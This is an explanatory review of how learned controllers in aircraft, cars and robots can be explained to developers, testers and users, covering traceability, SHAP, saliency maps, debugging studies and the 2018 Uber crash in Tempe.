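# Explaining learned controllers in aircraft, cars and robots: what developers, testers and users each need

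## Learned controllers and the three groups who need them explained

A learned controller, or learned policy, is a program that uses a machine's sensor readings to decide what the machine does next, and that engineers train instead of writing its rules by hand. Most are neural networks, which compute their output through long chains of multiplications and additions using adjustable numbers called weights. A network may have a few dozen weights or many millions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists aircraft uses that include taxiing, landing by camera and avoiding mid-air collisions. Cars and robots use learned controllers too. When such a program goes wrong, there are no written rules to look up, so the people who have to repair, approve or use the machine ask for an explanation, which researchers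 in explainable AI try to supply. These people need different explanations, since a passenger may have no use for one that helps an engineer find a fault, and a regulator may be unable to use one that reassures a passenger as evidence.

### How training produces a policy

In a simple example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car senses the gap *d* in metres and its speed *v* in metres per second, and it can brake, steer around the vehicle, or continue. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes a policy as π(*s*) = *a*, a function from the state *s* (here the gap and speed) to an action *a*. Some policies instead output a probability for each action.

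A programmer could write this policy by hand. If the brakes take 8 m/s off the car's speed every second, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, and three rules are enough:

- steer if the gap is shorter than *v*²/16, because braking alone can no longer prevent a crash;
- brake if the gap is longer than that, but by less than 15 metres;
- continue otherwise.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) stopping takes 25 metres, so the car brakes once the gap falls below 40 metres and swerves if it somehow finds itself inside 25. (These figures, like the others for this car, are illustrative. A real car has camera images to deal with and far more than three actions.)

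A small network can replace the rules. It has two inputs, eight intermediate units and three outputs, one score per action. It contains 51 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds. The car takes whichever action scores highest. Before training, the weights are random, so the car drives randomly.

Imitation learning fits the weights to examples. Engineers record human drivers, pairing each state with the action the driver took, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the 51 weights until the network's highest score usually falls on the driver's choice. Often a project has only such records to start from. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that engineers must train from fixed logs of the previous controller or human operator, and they warn that safety violations will be very rare in those logs. Drivers who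 keep a sensible distance leave almost no records of a 20-metre gap at 20 m/s, so the examples barely constrain what the network outputs there.

Reinforcement learning needs no driver to copy. Engineers choose a reward, say −100 for a collision and −1 for each second of hard braking, and the car tries actions, preferably in a simulator, and keeps what pays. One standard method, Q-learning, maintains an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects it after every step:

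*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available there; α sets how fast estimates change, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose the estimate for continuing at 30 metres and 20 m/s is −10, and the car continues. A second later the gap is 10 metres, nothing has gone wrong yet (*r* = 0), and the best estimate from the new state is −60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × −60 = −54, which makes it −14.4. After enough such corrections, braking has the higher value at 30 metres, and the car brakes there. When a network produces the estimates, each correction changes its weights.

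Neither procedure includes a step where someone states when the car should brake. A fault can therefore be in the driving records or the reward even when every line of code is correct. For example, if the reward penalises hard braking a little too heavily, the car will brake late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that much of the practical work goes into the reward, because owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise.

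### What happens to traceability

Ordinary safety software comes with a record of why each part is there. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires traceability: two-way links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the aim as having a requirement to justify every line of embedded code. In the hand-written controller, the requirement "brake when the gap is less than the stopping distance plus 15 metres" is linked to a single line of code. If an inspector finds a fourth rule that no requirement justifies, that rule should not be there.

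Training breaks those links. None of the 51 weights corresponds specifically to the braking requirement. Nearly every weight affects the scores in nearly every state, and a change that corrects braking at 40 metres may also move the point at which the car swerves. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a trained model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives, and they show that a second safeguard also fails. DO-178C also requires a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, since a line that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. The hand-written controller needs at least three tests to reach all its branches. A network performs the same arithmetic whatever the input, so one test runs all of it, and full coverage gives the inspector almost no information. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100%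 code coverage".

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) traces the problem to determinism, citing an aviation report, CoDANN II, for the claim that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical. That claim is right, but the paper also treats the network itself as non-deterministic, which seems too strong for the systems most developers want to certify. Once training stops and the weights are frozen, the example network returns the same action every time it receives 30 metres and 20 m/s, so an inspector can repeat any test. But passing a test at those values reveals little about how the network will act at 31 metres or at 30 m/s.

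Some proposals work around the missing trace. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as a detailed ("low-level") software requirement and then writing code that implements it. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure has no effect on safety. At Level D it sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing trace is not a problem there. This reading is legitimate, but it works because the standard requires so little at that level, and it would not help with a car's brakes. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) instead suggests linking requirements, data, software, the training process and test results. An inspector could then establish which driving records produced a given controller, but still not where in the controller the braking requirement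 is implemented.

### Three groups and their questions

Suppose the trained car, at 20 m/s, continues until the gap is 22 metres and then swerves. Developers, who build and repair the controller, ask what went wrong and what to change. They might add more records at that speed or reduce the penalty for braking. Testers ask whether the controller meets its requirements everywhere it will be used. They include certifiers and regulators, who must consider every gap and speed in the operational design domain (the declared conditions in which the car is meant to work), and crash investigators, who start from the gap and speed in a single crash. Users, who sit in the car or work beside the machine, ask what it will do next and when to step in.

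Other papers group people somewhat differently. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) has nearly the same three classes but places insurers among the regulators. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard on transparency for autonomous systems with five groups, adding bystanders and lawyers. They note that lawyers draw largely on information that certifiers, investigators and users already have. Under any grouping, people's needs are hard to guess, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) argues that engineers must elicit them from each group because no reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system exists.

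The most practical advice on who needs what comes from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. It relies on a distinction between global explanations, which describe how a controller behaves in general, and local ones, which account for a single action. "The car brakes inside two seconds' distance" is global. "It braked just now because the gap had fallen to 30 metres" is local. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, assigns mainly global explanations to developers, who have to predict where the model will misbehave, with some local ones for edge cases, and local explanations to end users. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, tie the choice to the stage of a project and list both kinds for verification, the stage at which testers look for weaknesses. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial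 intelligence explainability*, also from York, add the timing and separate the regulator from the investigator. Put together, their assignments come out roughly like this:

| Who | Question | Kind of explanation | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What went wrong, and what should change? | Mostly global, local for edge cases | During design and training |
| Testers approving a system | Does it meet its requirements everywhere? | Global, with local ones to expose weaknesses | Before deployment |
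| Testers investigating a crash | Why did it do that? | Local and global | After the event |
| Users | What will it do next, and when should I step in? | Local | As the machine acts |

The last row is the least convincing. A local explanation suits someone who receives a recommendation and has time to weigh it, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, and much of the York work draws on medicine. A driver wants to know what the car will do next. At 20 m/s, a 30-metre gap gives the driver 1.5 seconds, which is too short to read reasons, and McDermid and colleagues themselves doubt that explanations delivered at the moment of action would be useful to drivers of automated vehicles. Drivers need an accurate expectation of the car's behaviour beforehand, which is closer to a global explanation in simple words. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe allows for this. Its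 third level of transparency for users of robots is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and its fourth answers "what would you do if …?"

Testers also want explanations of the engineering, which no account of the network can supply. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that regulators need to know, for instance, whether the developers tested enough and whether they simplified the problem in acceptable ways.

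### What counts as an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is. It defines the term as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and the York paper adopts this definition, which allows two quite different approaches.

An interpretable controller is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as the three rules above or a small decision tree. Ward and Habli suggest a test of whether a person could take the inputs and produce the same outputs in reasonable time. Someone could do this by hand for the 51-weight network and still not know why it brakes, so the test should also require that they can follow the reasoning, not just do the arithmetic. A post hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of a controller that people cannot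 read directly. It may be a simpler model that approximates the whole network, or a statement of which inputs mattered in one case.

Post hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the action. An interpretable controller avoids this problem because it is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation can fit nearly all the evidence and still be wrong. Suppose the network has learned the original rule, stopping distance plus 15 metres, but an analyst who watches the car in town reports that it brakes whenever the obstacle is less than two seconds away. Both rules give a braking point of 24 metres at 12 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s, and they never differ by more than a metre between those speeds, so no ordinary test drive in town would distinguish them. On a motorway at 30 m/s, the analyst's rule gives a braking point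 of 60 metres, while the true rule gives about 71.

Ward and Habli report research which found that post hoc methods generally share this weakness, in that they cannot choose between explanations that fit equally well. The research also found that these methods miss causal relationships and that a tiny change of input can markedly change their output. This is a serious defect for testers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that explanations can give a certification authority confidence, but notes that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking.

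The last term, level of abstraction, means the vocabulary an explanation uses to describe events. A human level of abstraction describes them in the words people use for the task itself, such as "pedestrian ahead", rather than in terms of pixels or weights. The car's decision to brake at 30 metres and 20 m/s looks very different at each of three levels.

An explanation in terms of weights begins with one of the eight intermediate units, which computes 0.62*v* − 0.31*d* + 1.4 and outputs 4.5. Similar calculations for the other seven units follow, then the sums that produce the three scores. This explanation is completely faithful. Software can process it and a developer can change it, but nobody, including the developer, can see from it what the car will do at 50 metres.

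Input scores come from feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. One widely used method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory. It switches the inputs one at a time from a reference state to their actual values, then averages each input's effect over all possible orders. In the reference state here, the gap is 80 metres and the speed is 12 m/s, and the network gives braking a probability of 0.05. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the probability is 0.90. Shortening the gap alone raises it to 0.35, and raising the speed alone raises it to 0.10. The gap therefore adds 0.30 if it changes first and 0.80 if it changes second, an average of 0.55. Speed adds 0.05 if it changes first and 0.55 if it changes second, an average of 0.30. The two contributions sum to the full rise of 0.85.

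A developer can use these scores to look for faults. If speed had scored near zero, the network would not be using an input it needs, and the developer would know where to start looking. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists model debugging among the common uses of such methods. The scores don't help a passenger, but an investigator can use them with care, since they concern one state and depend on a reference that somebody chose.

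An explanation in traffic terms might read, "Braking for the stopped vehicle ahead. At this speed the car needs 25 metres to stop, and it has 30." A user can act on that, and a tester can compare it with the written requirement, because both use the same words. But an unfaithful explanation is also easiest to believe when it is written in these terms. A developer can check the explanation by changing the conditions it mentions. If the car is travelling at the same speed with 80 metres of clear road and the network still brakes, the explanation was wrong about the role of the gap. Even true statements can mislead. *Who Are You Explaining To?* cites studies in which explanations ill-suited to their readers led to misplaced reliance, although the underlying evidence was technically correct.

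Designers can sometimes make a learned system produce an intermediate result that people can understand. Ward and Habli describe a DeepMind system for eye disease in which one network turns a scan into a map of tissues and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can read the map, which matches a step in their own procedure, even though nobody can interpret either network. A car could similarly display the obstacle and the gap it has detected before a second component picks the action.

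### Understanding the controller or measuring its behaviour

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether anyone needs to understand a safety-critical controller or whether good evidence of how it behaves is enough.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and not for explanations of black boxes. The safety version of the argument starts from the limits of testing. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* warns that training can introduce unexpected behaviour which the usual checks neither measure nor prevent, and tests only ever sample the possible states. McDermid and colleagues supply an example from a hospital decision-support system. Two networks reached almost the same accuracy, 86.5% and 87.1%. Feature attribution showed that the slightly more accurate one gave more importance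 to patients' age and gender, while the other relied more on factors a clinician would consider, such as depth of breathing. The accuracy figures alone would have favoured the model that clinicians had more reason to question. (The attribution scores are themselves post hoc, and the comparison does not establish that either network harmed anyone.)

Explanations are not always necessary, however. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), following Doshi-Velez and Kim, says they are unnecessary when errors have no serious consequences, or when a problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people can trust the system despite some mistakes. Its example of a system that needs no interpretability is aircraft collision avoidance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for a learned emergency brake that reacts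 to pedestrians, and the brake's models do not explain their outputs. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), arguments in this field can be expected to rest on statistics about the failures that remain. If the example car makes 3,000 independent test approaches without a collision, for instance, its true collision rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble the approaches it will meet on the road.

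McDermid and colleagues consider interpretable models less powerful than many alternatives, and would accept a more powerful opaque controller if investigators could still analyse its accidents. The loss in performance from using an interpretable model varies by task and has to be measured. With two inputs, three rules can do the job without losing performance, but nobody has written a comparable set of rules for raw camera images.

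Many authors fully accept neither position. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods contribute to a safety argument but are not sufficient for one, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* also doubts that any single category of evidence could be enough. The published debate has run longest in medicine, but *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

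Much of the dispute concerns the proviso that the tests resemble the road. Suppose all 3,000 approaches took place in town, and the car, now travelling at 30 m/s, meets a stopped lorry 65 metres ahead. Anyone who can read the three rules can work out in a few seconds that a car following them will brake. The town tests do not show whether the network will brake, and the two-second explanation gives the wrong answer. To find out, someone has to test the network at that speed or prove mathematically what it will output there. Such a proof is possible for some networks and does not require a person to understand the network.

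## Developers searching trained controllers for faults

Developers can run a trained controller in simulation as often as they like, and many faults show up as crashes. An explanation helps them only if it points to a fault that those runs would have missed or leads them to the cause sooner. Researchers have looked for these benefits in three systems, using a different kind of explanation for each: a learned autopilot, a controller that steers around obstacles to a goal, and a toy car in traffic.

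### How SHAP shares out the credit

The autopilot study used SHAP, the method that split the braking decision between gap and speed in the earlier example. SHAP takes its formula from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among cooperating players. In a controller the players are the inputs, and the payoff is an output such as the probability of braking. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

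φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ]

The sum runs over every set *C* of inputs that leaves out *i*. |*C*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*C*) is the controller's output when it is given only those inputs. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to the set. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *C* come before *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four fairness conditions. Two of them are that the shares add up to the whole change in output, and that an input that never changes the output has a share of zero.

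Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply the formula to a self-driving vehicle at a junction. A road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles), and the vehicle turns right. Suppose it follows the direction alone, and picks a side at random when it cannot see the direction. The probability of turning right is then 1 with the whole sign or with the direction alone, and 0.5 with the distance alone or with nothing. For two inputs both fractions in the formula are ½, so

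φ(direction) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ(distance) = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Another vehicle turns right if it detects either "right" or "10 miles". The distance alone now gives a probability of 1, so each input gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25. Both vehicles turn right at this junction, and their scores differ only because they would act differently if part of the sign were covered.

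A trained network usually has no defined behaviour when part of the sign is covered, so the analyst has to define one. The marginal approach fills in the missing input with values drawn from all the records. The conditional approach uses only records that match the inputs still visible. The choice can change the scores. Suppose a network uses only the direction, left and right signs are equally common, and "10 miles" has only ever appeared with "right". With the direction covered, the marginal approach fills in "left" half the time, and the distance scores 0. The conditional approach always fills in "right", and the distance scores 0.25 although the network never uses it. Beechey and colleagues mostly prefer the conditional approach, which measures the information an input carries. The marginal approach is probably better for a developer who wants to know what the network itself depends on,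 even though it can feed the network combinations that never occur.

An input can also influence a controller's action without influencing the result. In the junction example, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels, because the left and right routes to the destination are the same length. Beechey and colleagues point out that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes, so a high score in that work does not show that an input affects how well the controller performs.

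### A learned autopilot close to the stall

de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, examined a controller that flies a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. One small network sets the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, and another sets the ailerons and rudder. Each has ten intermediate units, and both keep learning during the flight. Earlier work at Delft University of Technology had shown that in ordinary flight this design learns linear control laws, in which each deflection is a weighted sum of the inputs. The researchers wanted to know whether that still held where the aircraft itself responds non-linearly. They had the controller follow a swinging pitch rate at 56 and 58 m/s, when the aircraft stalls at about 55, and a swinging roll rate with the nose 13 degrees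 off the oncoming air.

For each manoeuvre, the Delft researchers chose a stretch of flight in which the weights had nearly settled, froze the weights at their values in the middle of it, and computed SHAP values from 200 random samples. They then plotted each input's SHAP value against the input. The plots were almost all straight lines, which a control engineer can read at a glance. For instance, the faster the nose rises, the harder the elevator pushes it down, which damps the motion. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses the same kind of plot to check that what an industrial compressed-air controller has learned is physically plausible.

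The rudder plots were less reassuring. They showed that when the nose was already swinging sideways, the controller's response to the yaw rate tended to add to the swing. The researchers traced this to the reward, which penalises errors in roll rate and sideslip but ignores yaw rate. The yaw rate creeps upwards in the flight recording, and they warn that this could eventually cause trouble. A developer could try adding a yaw-rate penalty and retraining the controller, which the study does not do.

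A ranked list of inputs would probably not have led anyone to this finding, because yaw rate would have been near the bottom. It moved the rudder by a few thousandths of a degree, against up to 0.4 degrees for the commanded roll rate. A low score can mean that an input is irrelevant to the task or that the reward did not encourage the controller to use it, and telling which takes some knowledge of aircraft. A score of zero can be even less informative. The commanded sideslip was 13 degrees in every sample, so swapping in its value from another sample changed nothing, and its score had to be zero even if the network relies on it heavily. The researchers suggest that the controller does not need this input, but a developer who deleted it on this evidence might find that the controller performs worse at other commanded angles.

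The list can still lead a developer to suspect a fault, for instance if speed has a near-zero score in the braking example or an input that should be irrelevant has a high one. The developer then has to find out whether the fault is real and, if so, what in the reward or the training data caused it.

The most useful step in the Delft study was checking SHAP's explanation. The researchers added the straight lines together to make a linear controller, ran it on the recorded flight states, and compared its commands with the network's. The aileron and rudder commands matched closely, but the elevator commands did not. In the slower pitching manoeuvre, the linear controller missed one of the frequencies in the elevator's movement entirely. SHAP assumes fixed weights, and even a shift of less than 8% of the largest weight was enough to change the control law. When the researchers analysed the flights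 in shorter pieces, the slopes of the lines changed from piece to piece and the match improved. The network was continually retuning a roughly linear law, much as conventional autopilots switch between linear controllers when flight conditions change. During stalls and recoveries, the law also became slightly nonlinear. The initial reading was therefore wrong for two of the three manoeuvres, and the plots alone did not show the error.

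Ordinary simulation revealed the worst failures. Training on the slower pitching manoeuvre failed about half the time. The aircraft stalled repeatedly in the faster one, and the controller later diverged, with the elevator chattering. At 14 degrees of sideslip, the aircraft needed slightly more rudder than it had. Simulations also showed that the aircraft recovered from its stalls about as well under a simple conventional controller, so the researchers credit the aircraft's natural stability rather than the learned controller.

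### Mapping risk across a controller's behaviour

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that SHAP values, which describe particular states, give no overall picture of what a controller does. To address this, they fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, to the SHAP results. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, however, the inputs were 16 unnamed features that a network had extracted from the screen. One resulting tree branches on whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, a rule that developers can read but that does not show what in the game the controller is responding to.

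Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, start from the overall picture. Their software samples a controller's behaviour, groups similar states into clusters, and labels each cluster in English with terms that a user has supplied. The result is a graph with clusters as nodes and actions as arrows, each arrow carrying the probability of the transition. This much comes from CAPS, an earlier method by the same group. xSRL adds two estimates to every node. One is the reward to expect from there, and the other is the risk:

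*Q*risk(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …

Here *c*₀ is the cost of breaking a safety constraint now, *c*₁ is the cost of breaking one a step later, and so on. This quantity is the *Q*(*s*, *a*) of Q-learning with costs in place of rewards, and developers can estimate it for any finished controller without examining the network's internals.

To expose weaknesses, the researchers ran a controller for 500 episodes of steering past obstacles to a goal and picked out the states in which the risk estimate exceeded a threshold. They ran it for another 500 episodes in which an adversary, trained to cause violations, chose some of the actions in those states. Then they compared the graphs from before and during the attack. With the adversary acting half the time, the controller's safety fell by about 72%. To fix this, they added a shield, which switches to a separate safety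 controller whenever the risk estimate is too high. The shield needs no retraining, and the same attack barely affected the best protected version.

The fault this attack found is harder to identify, because most controllers would do badly if someone kept replacing their actions with harmful ones. The attack shows where interference does the most damage, but it is less useful for finding mistakes the controller makes on its own. A program can also find the risky states by comparing a number with a threshold, without anybody reading the graph.

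The graph also only loosely matches the controller's behaviour. It predicted the controller's actual action 63.4% of the time in normal operation, 42.8% under attack, and about a third of the time for the three versions with safety measures. According to the paper's introduction, the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5%, but in the detailed results this holds for only one of the five controllers. Errors for the other four range from 43.1% to 62.8%.

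In the user study, 270 people, some second-year students and others online participants, each received one of three explanations. They watched videos of the controller succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the controller would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers, unprotected controller | Correct answers, protected controller |
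|---|---|---|
| Local: reward and risk at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global: the CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both together: xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the combination works best. But for the unprotected controller, the one a developer would need to repair, the combination did no better than the graph alone. The figures for protected controllers also seem to contain an error. The three controllers' scores with the graph alone are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, so xSRL's advantage there may be either 4 or 13 points. When asked which of two controllers was safer, about 81% of participants chose correctly with xSRL and 84% with the graph alone, but they had already seen the unprotected one fail on video, and no part of the study required them to find a fault.

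### Displaying crashes and near-crashes

*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays a controller's behaviour without examining the inside of its neural network. The controller drives a car across a grid with other traffic, where ice, sand and broken road can disturb a move at random. A state is called critical if a crash will follow within *D* steps unless a vehicle changes speed or direction. At each position on the map, the tool draws a disc with four rings, from *D* = 0 (a crash) in the centre to *D* = 3 at the edge, and colours each ring by how often that situation arose. Clicking on a disc lists the situations, and the user can replay any of them step by step, with the intended move shown beside the actual one. Comparing the two moves lets a developer distinguish a skid on ice from a bad decision, and only a bad decision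 is a reason to retrain the controller.

Half of 68 students used the tool, and the other half used plain replays that did not mark dangerous moments. In one task, the students had 20 minutes to classify prepared situations, for example as an unavoidable accident or a crash avoided by luck. The tool group did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.08 to 1.00). The paper's introduction still lists better classification among its results. In the other task, the students had 30 minutes to find their own example of each type. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers and explained 90% of them correctly, a 22% improvement over the comparison group. These differences were significant at the 99% level.

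The display helped people find dangerous situations, but there is little evidence that it helped them judge a situation they had already been shown. Some of the improvement in finding them may come from marking the crashes, so a sortable list of collisions would have been a stronger baseline than plain replays.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a related tool that lets users request clips of particular behaviour, such as a car starting in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ending in lane 4. Participants with some knowledge of AI did better at a debugging task with it than with a fixed selection of clips, and they formed and discarded their own hypotheses as they worked. Both tools can show only what happened in the recorded runs.

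### Saliency maps and the objection to them

When a controller's input is an image, attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that affected the output. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. People tend to read the bright regions as what the controller is "looking at" and to build an explanation of its behavior on that assumption.

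Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing controllers, drawn from saliency maps in 11 papers, and found that only three had been tested further. They proposed testing whether a map really shows that a controller has learned some concept by changing the game while keeping the concept intact. If the map does show this, its pattern should stay intact too.

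In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, saliency maps light up around a "tunnel" through the bricks. A popular explanation was that the controller had learned to aim for the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues slid the whole wall sideways and found that the brightness faded when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's position. In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, nearby enemies seemed brighter to them, but they measured almost no relation between brightness and distance, even when they moved the enemies themselves.

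Their other Amidar test is more interesting for a developer. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, although a player has no need to read it. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The controller then played worse, to varying degrees and usually because it died early, while the maps hardly changed. The maps had correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they could not show how it affected play. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot establish them.

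Later work has mostly accepted this criticism of heat maps. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) still calls them potentially fragile and unreliable, and adds that attention weights, which some driving networks compute as part of their normal operation, can suggest a plausible but false explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) agrees that earlier studies used the maps mainly for exploration, and tries to turn them into a measurement by tracking how attention patterns develop during training. Saulières surveys a study in which controllers' maps grew more like human visual attention as learning progressed. The comparison is useful, but a controller whose map resembles human attention could still choose the wrong action.

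A more practical approach is to use the heat maps to direct testing. *XMutant* (2025) uses local explanations to steer a test generator towards inputs on which a network is likely to fail. It also describes ThirdEye, a system that treats unusual heat maps from a lane-keeping network as a warning that the network may soon fail. Neither method requires anyone to interpret a map correctly, because a misleading map leads only to a wasted test or a false alarm.

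### Whether explanation found anything that testing would have missed

For two game-playing controllers, an explanation suggested which test to run, and an altered version of the game supplied the evidence. The Amidar controller depended on the displayed score, which should have been irrelevant. Ordinary play would never have revealed this, because the displayed score always agrees with what has happened. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a similar discovery in Pong. Its controller works through concepts that people can read, and these suggested that it was tracking the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The two usually move together, so normal games hid the problem. The researchers tested this with a version of the game in which the opponent was invisible but still playing.

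In the experiments closer to real machines, explanations contributed less to finding faults. In the Delft study, SHAP connected the rudder's behaviour with a gap in the reward, but the flight recording already showed the rising yaw rate, and the gap was visible in the reward formula. SHAP may have saved an engineer some time, but the study did not measure this. xSRL found the controller's weak points with a numerical threshold, and the driving display can only arrange the results of tests already run.

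Studies with planted faults give a more reliable measure because the researchers know what there is to find. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite one in which researchers hid the ship's position from a controller for Space Invaders. Explanations that used altered game screens raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. But Rachum and colleagues found no study that compares several explanation methods on the same controlled set of faults. They propose to break controllers deliberately, for example with a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, give an AI coding agent one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how well the repaired controller performs. In one version of the test, the agent gets only the code, the controller and the simulator, which provides the comparison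 without explanations that the flight and driving studies lack. The proposal does not yet have results.

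## Finding the cause of self-driving crashes and recalls

A crash investigator, unlike a researcher with a simulator, starts with one event on a real road and depends on whatever data the car saved. The investigator must use that record to work out why the car acted as it did, and someone must then confirm that the repair works. Companies and regulators often treat these jobs as one, but a complete record can leave the reason unclear, and engineers can understand a fault and still fail to repair it.

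### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates such accidents without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline drawn from the car's data:

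| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
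| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The radar first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, so the sensors worked. To predict where something is going, software needs its position at two or more times. Uber's system kept this tracking history for each object but stopped using it whenever the object's label changed, which left the software with one position and no direction of travel. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and neither assumption fits a person walking across the road.

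The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, but the software still predicted travel along the next lane because that was the goal assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

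The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Within its own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres (a rough calculation from the recorded speed). When the software first placed the pedestrian fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

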